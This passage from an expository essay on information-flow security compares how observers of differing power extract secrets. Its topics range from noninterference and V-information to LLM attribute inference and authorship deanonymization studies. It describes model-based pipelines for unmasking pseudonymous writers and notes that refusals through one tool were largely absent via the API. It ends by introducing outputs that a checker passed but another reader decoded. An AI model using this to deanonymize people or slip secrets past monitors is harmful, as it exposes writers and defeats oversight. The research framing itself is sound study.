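Now suppose the observer reads o exactly but knows only that p is even. As p ranges over the even numbers, 2h² + p takes every even value, whatever h is. The set of possible outputs is therefore the same for every secret, so the program passes the general version. But if she later learns p, she can calculate the size of h. A certificate under the general version can thus stop applying when the observer learns a public input. One under the narrow version still applies, because it already compares runs with the same p and different secrets, and so covers an observer who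 knows p exactly. The narrow version is therefore safer when the observer may know more than the checker assumed, though it can reject programs because of deceptive flows.

The general version also ignores probabilities. Suppose the observer knows that p is even and thinks it is almost certainly 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. She reads 206. Subtracting each candidate from 206 and halving the result gives 103, 102, 101, 100 and 99, of which only 100 is a square. She has good reason to believe that h is 10 or −10, although the certificate was formally correct and every secret is still possible. The public number p was acting like the coin toss in the one-time pad, so it protected h only to the extent that she couldn't guess p.

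### Computing the answer for real programs

The example took a few lines of algebra because the whole program is one formula. In general, the derivation needs the program's semantics, a mathematical description of what the program does on every input. Mastroeni calls the construction "really complex" for this reason.

No algorithm can find the strongest safe observer for every program. A program could run another program, Q, and then print the secret if Q ever finishes. It leaks exactly when Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes. Practical tools therefore have to leave some cases undecided. The analyser in *Sound Symbolic Execution via Abstract Interpretation and its Application to Security* (2023) either proves noninterference, finds values that refute it, or reaches no conclusion.

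Approximation is awkward here because noninterference concerns pairs of runs. Mastroeni and Pasqua, in *Statically Analyzing Information Flows*, note that it is a property of sets of executions and that verifying such properties soundly is not trivial. *Wanilla* (2025), an analysis for the low-level language WebAssembly, illustrates the difficulty with a public variable called `payload`. A simple analyser correctly concludes that `payload` could hold any value, but this doesn't establish that two runs with the same public inputs leave the same value in it, as noninterference requires. *Wanilla* therefore combines value tracking with labels that follow data through the program.

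Analysing a program one instruction at a time and merging the results also saves effort, but the observer this produces may be much weaker than necessary. Mastroeni applies the shortcut to a program that computes 2h² in two steps, first setting l to 2h and then multiplying l by h. On its own, the second step can turn l = 1 into any whole number, so every number has to go in one group. The shortcut therefore produces only the blind observer, against whom any program is safe. It can also produce an observer who is too strong, although the thesis treats this result as harmless. If a program sets l to 2h and then adds 1, the first step forces only the even numbers into one group, and the second forces no numbers together. The merged observer can still tell odd numbers apart, and the program's outputs are all odd, so she can work out h. In the 2013 survey, Mastroeni described the approach as "still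 quite far from a practical exploitation".

### Seeing a difference and working out a secret

The survey distinguishes limiting what an attacker can observe from limiting how much she can compute. Abstractions limit only what she can observe. If a program multiplies two secret prime numbers and prints the product, different pairs of primes give different products, so the method treats an observer who sees the exact product as learning both primes. It does this both for 15, which is easy to factor, and for the product of two 300-digit primes, which nobody is known to be able to factor. Mastroeni's thesis mentions separate work by Peeter Laud that limits the attacker's computing time instead.

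The method is more reliable when it finds an observer harmless, because that result, like the proof for the one-time pad, holds however skilled she is. The difficulty is ensuring that she sees only the parity of 2h² + p. A programmer can do this by printing `(2*h*h + p) mod 2` instead of the full number. Every reader of the new program is then a parity observer of the old one, so the programmer can use the strongest harmless observer as a specification of what is safe to publish.

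The groups can't be derived for text from a language model, because nobody has a usable description of which texts would follow from which secrets. The reader also sees every character, so she already observes as much as the exact observer. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. If a model gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, it can produce any text whatever the secret is. Mastroeni's extension to programs with several possible outcomes compares sets of possible outputs, and these sets would be the same for every secret. The model would therefore count as safe against an exact reader even if one secret made a revealing sentence a thousand times more likely than another did.

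One could describe the reader by her guesses, putting two texts in the same group if she makes the same guess about the secret from both. This is a legitimate abstraction, since every text leads to one guess. But one can find the groups only by giving her the texts and recording her guesses, and a better reader would group them differently.

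## Measuring what a particular predictor can extract

To describe a reader by her guesses, we need a way to score them. Xu and colleagues use the *log loss*. The reader gives a probability to each possible value of the secret, and her loss is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the true one. She loses 1 bit if she gave it 1/2, 2 bits if she gave it 1/4, and nothing if she was certain and right. They use this score to define *predictive V-information*, which measures how much an output helps a particular kind of predictor.

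The V stands for a *predictive family*, the set of all prediction rules the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an output x and returns a probability f\[x\](y) for every value y of the secret. It also has a default answer, f\[∅\](y), for when there is no output. (Here X is the output and Y the secret, which reverses the letters used for channels above.) The definition has three parts:

H_V(Y|∅) = the smallest average of −log₂ f\[∅\](Y) that any f in V achieves

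H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f\[X\](Y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The first line gives the reader's average loss when she uses her best rule without the output. The second gives her average loss when she has the output and uses her best rule for that case, which may be a different one. The V-information is the difference, in bits. "Smallest" includes a value that the rules approach but never reach.

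Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance. If some rule in the family can return certain probabilities, the family must also contain a rule that returns them whatever the output is. The reader can then ignore any output that doesn't help her, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

### Two published bits

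Suppose a system publishes two bits, a and b, from two separate tosses of a fair coin. The secret is Y = a ⊕ b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. The two bits determine the secret, so the mutual information between the pair and the secret is 1 bit.

Now take a reader who can use only logistic predictors, a standard tool of statistics. A logistic predictor calculates a score

z = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

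and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 means fifty-fifty, and a large positive score means that Y is almost certainly 1. The reader may choose any weights she likes.

No choice of weights helps her. She wants low scores for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where Y is 0, and high scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where Y is 1. But the first two scores have the same total as the last two, 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂. For a score z, her loss is log₂(1 + e^u), where u is z when Y is 0 and −z when Y is 1. This function curves upwards, so her average loss over the four equally likely pairs is at least the loss at the average value of u. That average is 0 because the two totals cancel, so her average loss is at least log₂(1 + e⁰), which is 1 bit. Without the output her average loss would also be 1 bit, because the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the V-information is 0.

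Suppose she may also use the product of the two bits, so that her score is

z = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab.

She sets the weights to −k/2, k, k and −2k for some positive k. The score is then −k/2 when the bits agree and k/2 when they differ, so her loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)) in every case. This is about 0.45 bits for k = 2 and 0.01 bits for k = 10. The loss never reaches zero, because no finite score gives certainty, but she can make it as small as she likes by increasing k. The V-information is therefore 1 bit for her, although the system published the same two bits to both readers.

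### Leakage created by computation

Mutual information can never rise when someone processes an output. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

a result called the data-processing inequality. To see why it holds, take the best rule for predicting the secret from t(X). Applying t to the original output and then using that rule is itself a way of predicting the secret from X. A family that contains every rule contains this two-step procedure, so its best loss from X is at least as low as its best loss from t(X).

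A restricted family may not contain the two-step procedure. Suppose t replaces the pair (a, b) with (a ⊕ b, b). This loses no information, since applying ⊕ with b again recovers a, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. But the reader without the product can now put a large weight on the first number and ignore the second. Her V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, although her family of predictors has not changed.

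A V-information figure therefore applies to readers who feed the released output to their predictors unchanged, and someone who transforms it first may extract more. If one person finds such a transformation and posts it online, everyone else can extract more too, even from outputs that the system released long ago.

Xu and colleagues also tested data that had been processed to make information harder to extract. "Fair representations" turn a person's record into a set of numbers meant not to reveal a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Designers train the encoder against an opponent, a neural network that tries to recover the attribute, until the opponent does badly. Xu and colleagues trained representations against one family of neural networks and then attacked them with others, using three datasets common in fairness research. The representations worked well against the family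 used in training but failed against different ones, so driving the usable information towards zero for one kind of predictor did not guarantee the same for another.

Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for complicated data. V-information is more practical, because Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate it reliably from examples if the family of predictors is not too rich. For typical families, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. A richer family needs more examples for the same accuracy, so a powerful reader is harder to measure than a weak one. Estimating Critch's exfiltration by comparing two trained predictors would in effect be a measurement of this kind.

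V-information is an average, so it can be low even when one person is badly exposed. Suppose each of a thousand people has a secret bit, and a published report reveals one person's bit and nothing about the others. The average is only 0.001 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a pointwise version, which scores each case separately and would give the exposed person a score of 1 bit. The pointwise score can also be negative. If a reader gave the truth a probability of 1/2 before seeing the output and 1/4 afterwards, the score would be −1 bit.

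### Where a reader's skill comes from

V-information takes the reader's family of predictors as fixed. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data when there is no particular secret to find. They divide the content of the data into time-bounded entropy, which remains unpredictable to such an observer, and *epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity), which is the structure the observer can absorb into its model.

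A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model on the data, plot its loss as it learns, and measure the area between the curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.2 bits over a thousand examples and then stays there, the area is 400 bits. A record of fair coin tosses would leave the loss at 1 bit throughout, so its epiplexity would be zero.

Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine which squares of a grid are filled at the next step. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules. A limited observer does better by learning to recognise the objects that emerge and how they move, and so may learn more structure than the rules contain. By contrast, a strong pseudorandom generator, cryptography's standard example of security against limited computation, produces output that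 looks like noise to any efficient observer without the key.

This work bears on informational boundaries because a reader can learn from some outputs how to interpret others. Someone who has studied thousands of solved cases may discover that the product ab matters, and can then apply it to a pair of bits that she could not have interpreted before. A collection of documents that contains no information about a secret might therefore increase what a later document reveals. But epiplexity cannot measure that increase. Finzi and colleagues stress that it counts the structure a model extracts whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task, so data with a high score may be useless for guessing any particular secret.

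### The observer who forgets

A certificate against the strongest reader does not always cover weaker ones, although in every example so far the more powerful reader extracts at least as much as the weaker one. Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, showed that when permissions change over time, a program may be secure against an observer with perfect memory but insecure against one who forgets.

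The result depends on what it means to withdraw a permission. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (van Delft, Hunt and Sands, 2015) describes an employer who lets someone in the personnel department see a sensitive record for a while. The program shows her the record, withdraws the permission, and then prints the number 2. This program does nothing wrong, although she still knows what was in the record. A rule that limited her total knowledge to what the current policy allows would reject it. Under that rule, every withdrawal would also apply to the past, so nobody could ever use a temporary permission.

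Askarov and Chong therefore limit what each output adds. Let K be the set of secrets that the observer considers possible before the output, and K′ the set she considers possible after it. Let P be the set of secrets that the policy in force does not allow her to distinguish from the true one. The output is acceptable if

K′ ⊇ K ∩ P.

In words, she may rule out only secrets that she had already ruled out or that the policy lets her rule out now.

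Suppose a program has a secret digit x, which is 5. The program prints x while observers have permission to see it, prints the word "done", withdraws the permission, and prints x again. One observer remembers everything. The other remembers only the latest output and the number of outputs so far, so she is one of the "bounded memory" attackers described in the lecture slides *Language-based Information Security* (Chong, 2012). Both know the program's code.

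| Output | May she learn x now? | Possible digits, perfect memory | Possible digits, latest output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| "done" | Yes | 5 | 0 to 9 |
| 5 | No | 5 | 5 |

At the last output, P contains all ten digits, because the policy no longer lets the observer learn anything about x. For the observer with perfect memory, the set of possible digits is {5} both before and after the output, so the condition holds and the program is secure against her. The forgetful observer goes from ten possible digits to one. She learns about 3.3 bits that the policy does not allow her to learn, so the program is insecure against her.

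The forgetful observer never knows more than the one with perfect memory. The slides state a theorem that, for all programs and at any moment, an observer with perfect memory has ruled out every secret that any other observer of the same outputs has ruled out. The observer with perfect memory passes the test because she had nothing left to learn.

Requiring security against forgetful observers means deciding which ones to include. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) reports Askarov and Chong's worry that the set of all such observers includes "wilfully stupid" ones, whom no reasonable designer would try to guard against. Van Delft and colleagues dealt with the troublesome cases by assuming that every observer knows how far the program has progressed. They could then prove their method secure against all forgetful observers, under a definition of security that tolerates slow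 leaks through the program's progress. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) suggests that the choice of observers could be seen as a matter of policy.

In *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, Ahmadian and Balliu argue that the fault lies in the policy change. They say it makes no sense for a policy to forbid an observer with perfect memory to know something she has already seen, and they propose ruling out such changes. They prove that under this rule, a program that is secure against an observer with perfect memory is also secure against one with bounded memory and one who forgets at each policy change, which restores the expected ranking of observers.

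They also show that limiting what an observer newly learns can miss a real leak. Suppose that Alice earns 40,000 and Bob earns 60,000, and both allow Eve to learn their salaries. The program shows her only the average, 50,000. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve that Bob earns 60,000. If Eve remembers the average, she can double it and subtract 60,000 to get Alice's salary. Askarov and Chong's condition accepts this for an observer with perfect memory. Eve already knows the average before the last output, and the policy still lets her learn Bob's salary, so the condition allows her to combine them and learn Alice's. Under Ahmadian and Balliu's rule, Alice's withdrawal is already inconsistent with what Eve knows, so the program does not satisfy it.

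Under perfect memory, their rule also rejects a streaming service that shows Alice a film, ends her subscription and then displays only "NoSubscription!", even though the message reveals nothing. They suggest loosening the new policy to allow whatever the observer has already learned, but the service may then show the film again, which ending the subscription was supposed to prevent. For that case they recommend modelling an observer who forgets. They acknowledge that a real person may not suddenly forget everything, and describe the forgetful observer as a way to express that a new policy should apply regardless of what people have already seen. A company, for example, may want to block a former employee from its files even if she has kept copies.

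*Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) makes this choice explicit in the policy. A persistent policy allows a system to repeat what it has already released, and a transient one does not. A library that takes back a book may still show a reader the notes she made from it, so its policy is persistent. A shop's policy on card numbers is transient, because after the payment the system must not reveal the number again, even to a merchant who has already seen it. The program that prints 5 twice is secure under a persistent policy but not under a transient one. Ching and Zhang built a checker for both kinds of policy as an extension of Rust, and proved that the programs it accepts obey their policies. They note that some programs are still secure under one existing definition and insecure under another.

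### What an output teaches

A strong reader can also have nothing left to learn because she worked out the secret from public information. Return to the two bits, and suppose the system published a and b years ago. Today it prints the secret, a ⊕ b, outright. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of V-information that fits this situation. It measures what a reader can use in an output beyond a variable she already holds. Writing W for the old bits, the quantity is

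H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|W, X).

The reader without the product could learn nothing from the old bits, so today's output lowers her loss from 1 bit to 0, a gain of 1 bit. The reader with the product already had a loss of 0, so she gains nothing from the output. Both readers now know the secret, but a tester who used only the stronger reader and measured only what the output added would see no leak today.

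The same thing happens when the public information is the procedure that generates the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a simulator that generates artificial market crises. A risk model that receives only the simulated prices can learn a good deal from them, because it has to infer the pattern itself. If the model also receives the simulator's code, it may have far less left to learn from the prices.

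Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family of predictors can never increase the best loss, either with or without the output. V-information is the difference between those two losses, so it can shrink if a larger family reduces the loss without the output more than the loss with it. The more capable reader then still guesses at least as well when given the output, but the output improves its guesses less.

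A limit on what each output adds can therefore lead to different decisions from a limit on what the observer knows in total. Take the secret h from the first section, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. Suppose the observer may ask yes-or-no questions, and the owner allows any answer that reveals at most 1 bit. She can learn h by asking whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 3, and one more well-chosen question, even though each answer obeys the rule.

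In *Dynamically Enforcing Knowledge-based Security Policies*, Hicks describes the alternative, in which the owner estimates what the observer believes, updates the estimate after each answer, and refuses any question whose answer could push the observer's knowledge past a threshold. If no value of h may become more probable than 1/4, the owner answers the question about odd numbers and refuses the next one. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* represents the estimate as a probability distribution over the secret. The method depends on the accuracy of that estimate, so an observer who knew more about h at the start than the owner assumed could pass the threshold unnoticed.

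### Four ways to be more capable

One observer can be more capable than another by seeing more, knowing more beforehand, computing more or remembering more. An observer may be ahead in one of these and behind in another. For example, a person with a notebook full of old outputs may be unable to decode any of them, while a program that could decode them all may store nothing between sessions.

For a claim about total knowledge, checking against an observer who is at least as strong in all four respects also covers the weaker observers, at least on average. She has everything they used and can reproduce any guess they could make, so if she cannot guess the secret well, they cannot either. Such an observer is hard to find, and neither the hospital's ophthalmologists nor the image classifier was one.

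Testing only an observer who is strongest in every respect is not enough to check a claim about what an output adds. More memory or background knowledge can leave her less to learn from the output, and so can more computing power if it lets her work out the secret from what was already public. A tester who wants to cover weaker observers has to include some of them.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a document reveals which of two illnesses a patient has. It tests the document with a language model that has already read the patient's public posts. The model's average loss is 0.05 bits before it reads the document and 0.04 bits afterwards, so the document appears to add 0.01 bits. A neighbour who has never seen the posts might see their loss fall from 1 bit to 0.04. The company would miss this if it reported only the difference for its strongest model. Reporting both losses would show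 that the model could already identify the illness, and that its small gain is a poor guide to what the neighbour would learn.

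## One text, several readers: attribute and authorship inference

The two published bits gave one reader a full bit of information about the secret and the other none. Researchers have found similar gaps in ordinary writing by keeping the text fixed and changing who or what reads it. In *attribute inference*, the reader guesses a personal fact that the text doesn't state, such as the writer's age or home town. In *authorship inference*, the reader guesses who wrote the text.

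### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They used the pages that about 58,000 volunteers had "liked" on Facebook to train statistical models to predict facts the volunteers had supplied about themselves. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which about 85% of the time. The method needed many people whose answers were already known, so inferring a new fact, or using data other than likes, meant collecting new examples.

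Language models don't need such a collection. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave Reddit comments to nine ready-made models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked them to infer facts about the writers. In one example, the writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, because drivers there use this unusual manoeuvre.

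The main test used 520 public profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling eight kinds of attribute, including age, location, income and relationship status. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments. The best model's first guess matched the human label about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched about 95% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labelling did, which would reduce the 112 hours to about half an hour.

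The accuracy figures measure agreement with well-informed human guesses, because nobody asked the Reddit users for their actual details. If no labeller noticed that a profile revealed the writer's income, the income went unlabelled, and a model that inferred it got no credit. The experiment shows that a model can come close to a careful human reader with less information, but it was poorly suited to detecting whether a model can infer things that people miss.

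Later systems automate more of the work. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, in which several language-model agents work together to profile a user from that user's posts. At least 85% of its inferences about a sample of Reddit users were accurate, and its most confident inferences all matched human judgment.

Privacy researchers have rarely studied this kind of observer. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that 92% dealt with models repeating their training data or with cryptographic protection for conversations. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference and two other problems. A model can draw inferences even from comments written after it was trained, which it could not have memorized.

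### Matching accounts

A reader who has inferred someone's city, job and age has narrowed down who that person could be. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could complete the identification by matching profiles that belong to the same person. In outline, a model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, a search finds the most similar profiles in another collection, and a model compares the candidates and either chooses one or makes no guess.

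*Recall* is the share of people with a match in the collection whom the system matches correctly, and *precision* is the share of the system's guesses that are correct. A system that guesses rarely can have high precision and low recall. Lermen and colleagues reached up to 68% recall at 90% precision. For 1,000 people who all have a match, this means 680 correct guesses, about 76 wrong ones and no guess for the other 244. The best method without a language model had a recall near 0%.

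One experiment gave the language models and the older method the same data. The researchers took Reddit users who discussed films in several forums and reduced each user's posts to two lists of titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the language models matched 2.8% of users and the older method matched none. At 90% precision, letting the models reason for longer raised their recall from 5.2% to 8.5%. The amount of text had a larger effect, with recall rising from 3.1% for users whose lists had one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

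All these figures assume that everyone has a match, and precision falls when many people don't. Suppose we add 9,000 people without a match to the 1,000 above, and the system wrongly names someone for 5% of them. That adds 450 wrong guesses, so 680 of 1,206 guesses are right, a precision of 56%. The attacker can restore precision by guessing less often, which lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had one.

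Some of the test accounts belonged to people who had openly linked them to a LinkedIn profile. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before testing, but people who link their accounts openly may be less careful than someone trying to hide. Recall could therefore be much lower for careful users.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is the cost. In another of their experiments, an agent that searched the web for a person's identity cost between one and four dollars per profile. Many people who post under a pseudonym have assumed that an observer could identify them but wouldn't spend the hours it takes. That assumption can fail if identification becomes cheaper, even if observers become no more skilled.

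### Fifteen thousand anonymous reviews

The matching system had a collection of candidates to search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a model a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The model had to identify the author from what it had learned during training.

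Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers judge submitted papers anonymously, and neither these reviews nor their writers' identities were ever public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the study's authors, a former programme chair of the conference, had ethical approval to study the reviews. He ran this part alone and reported only overall results.

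Five models read the same reviews:

| Model | Developer | Reviewers named correctly | Minimum information in a review (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.4% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% | 3.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% | 0.3 |

A random pick from the list of reviewers would be right once in 3,342 tries, or 0.03% of the time. The scoring allows small differences in how a name is written, such as a missing middle name. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.1%.

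The last column is a calculation from the scores, and it shows why a successful guess sets a minimum for what a text reveals. Suppose each reviewer wrote the same number of reviews. Picking out one of 3,342 equally likely people takes about 11.7 bits. Once we have Fable 5.2's guess, two things remain uncertain. One is whether the guess is right, which is worth about 1 bit. The other is who wrote the review if the guess is wrong. That happens 44.6% of the time and leaves at most 11.7 bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most

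0.99 + 0.446 × 11.7 ≈ 6.2 bits,

so the guess supplied at least 5.5 bits on average. Since the model worked out its guess from the review, the review must contain at least that much information about its writer. This argument is known as Fano's inequality.

A tester who had only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could have correctly reported that the reviews revealed at least 0.3 bits. The reviews are the same in every row, so the true figure is between 5.5 and 11.7 bits. The 5.5-bit minimum holds even if other readers fail, and a better reader could raise it again.

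The table doesn't show why one model does better than another. Every model saw only a single review and the same instructions, but the models differ in both knowledge and reasoning ability. They also ran at their developers' default settings, which set reasoning effort to high for Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and to medium for the other three.

Someone who reviewed a paper in 2020 could reasonably have assumed that only the paper's authors and the conference organisers would read her review. Her text hasn't changed since then, but the models that can now read it are better at identifying who wrote a text, and they are still improving quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 less than two months later. On a set of new Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 identified 17% of the usernames and Fable 5.2 identified 31%.

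### What the reader knows

Desai and colleagues wanted to know whether the models were recognising people whose writing appeared often in their training data. They couldn't inspect that data, so they gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They then compared the ratings with the model's success at identifying the person's texts.

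Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, 20% of those by authors it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated as unknown. Across all the kinds of text in the study, it identified the writers of fewer than 2% of texts by people unknown to it. Fable 5.2 showed the same pattern on the ICML reviews, where it named 76% of the reviewers it rated 3 and none of those it rated 0.

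Other signs of exposure also predicted identification. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of those by users who hadn't posted there at all. The familiarity rating was a better predictor than the number of posts. If we take one account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher post count about 78%.

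This is good evidence that background knowledge matters, but nobody ran a controlled experiment by training two copies of a model, one with a writer's work and one without. Familiar authors may also write more distinctively, or about narrower subjects, than unfamiliar ones. For the ICML reviewers, the best outside measure of exposure was how often a person's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of web text. This measure had only a modest correlation (0.31) with Fable 5.2's success.

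Most little-known writers in the study therefore remained anonymous to these models. But a model's failure to name a writer is weak evidence that nobody can identify her from her text. If her only readers are friends and colleagues, the strongest observer may well be a colleague who has read her emails for ten years.

### How hard the reader thinks

The reasoning effort setting controls how much work a model does before answering. Changing it leaves the text and the trained model alone, so it comes close to varying only inferential power. Desai and colleagues varied this setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows the share that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly.

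| How familiar Fable 5.2 was with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Extra effort helped most with slightly familiar accounts. It hardly helped with very familiar ones, which the model already identified at the lowest setting. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where longer reasoning improves models' recall of rare facts more than common ones. Similarly, a person who can't place a voice on the telephone may recognise it after a minute's thought, but only if she has heard it before.

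The rise from 8% to 38% is based on only 19 accounts, so its exact size is uncertain. A paired comparison of the two settings gives a larger rise, from 8.4% to 44.2%. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on the accounts each had a little information about, with Opus 5.5 going from 11.2% to 33.6%.

Anyone who tests a boundary with a model therefore has to report the model's effort setting as well as its name. A tester who ran Fable 5.2 at low effort would have found these slightly familiar writers fairly safe, but someone else could have identified more than a third of them by running the same model at higher effort.

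Which comments the model gets right also varies from run to run. Over five runs on the full set of Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's overall score stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the model named the right account at least once for 36.8% of the comments. An attacker can't simply pick out the correct run, but a tester who runs the model only once will miss some texts that are at risk.

### Which parts of the text give the writer away

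Desai and colleagues also varied how much of a text the reader could see. For 34 recent research papers on language technology, they gave Opus 5.5 either five topic keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named at least one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers when given the keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right for 76%. Knowing who works on a subject therefore explains a good part of the success, but the rest of the text adds a lot.

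Self-citation is an obvious clue to who wrote a review. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of published journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews did so, but the model still named the reviewer in 17% of the rest. The 17% would be higher without the many reviews that a detector judged to be AI-written, because the models could rarely name their supposed authors.

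Other clues identify a writer only in combination. Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for a *Nature* journal from his description of himself as mainly a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing. Many people fit each of these clues, but very few fit all of them. The reviewer could have read his text several times without finding a sentence that gave him away.

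### When to believe a guess

An attacker who gets a name still has to decide whether to believe it. The confidence that the better models gave with each answer was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and had a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's confidence was of little use, because it had the highest average confidence and the worst accuracy.

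A model's confident answer doesn't prove authorship. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the accounts it knew and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user. Someone could use such imitations to make an innocent person look like the author of an anonymous post.

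Refusals gave little protection. When the researchers used Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments. When they sent requests directly through the API, the number was only 14. A tester who used only Claude Code would have mistaken some of the missing answers for a limit on what the model could infer.

### Rewriting the text

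A writer who knows about these results might ask another model to rewrite her text before she publishes it. Desai and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 4 Argon to make each writer's style harder to recognise while keeping the content. They then gave the rewritten texts to Opus 5.5 and to Gemini 4 Argon itself.

The rewriting lowered accuracy, but by how much depended on the kind of text. On a separate set of private reviews contributed by six researchers, the two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on research papers. Given 34 stories by writers whose work it recognized very well, it named the writer of 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

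A rewrite that preserves a paper's content also preserves any clues in that content, such as an unusual problem, even if every sentence changes. Fable 5.2, the strongest reader in the study, wasn't part of this test, so it may identify more of the rewritten texts than these figures show.

### The reader a writer imagines

Writers make an informal boundary claim whenever they decide that a post is safe to publish, and the modelled observer is whatever reader they have in mind. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can imagine a language model as that reader. They surveyed 240 US adults, most of whom used AI chatbots at least a few times a week.

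Each participant read four short texts from a set of 32. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each text, such as the writer's occupation or place of birth, though the text didn't state it. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight, and did only a little better than chance. The texts were artificial and the participants hadn't written them. People may judge their own writing better, because they know which facts they want to hide, or worse, because clues about their own lives seem too ordinary to notice.

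Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. Only 28% of the rewrites succeeded, meaning that the researchers' own inference system could no longer find the attribute. Participants did better than Rescriber, a tool for removing personal information, but worse than ChatGPT given the same task. A stronger model might still have inferred the attribute from some of the successful rewrites.

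Participants most often paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making details more general or ambiguous worked better. Someone who completely rewords the complaint about the intersection still reveals Melbourne if she mentions the hook turn. Writing instead that she always gets stuck waiting to turn would remove that clue.

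## Outputs passed as harmless and then decoded

A writer who takes the hook turn out of her complaint still needs a way to tell whether the new version is safe. The same problem arises with language-model assistants, which read their users' private records and then write to hotels, colleagues and shops. The usual safeguard is to have a person or program check an output and decide whether it reveals anything. This checker stands in for every later reader, but in several experiments from 2025 and 2026, a different reader recovered a secret from outputs that a checker had passed.

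### A refrigerator for insulin

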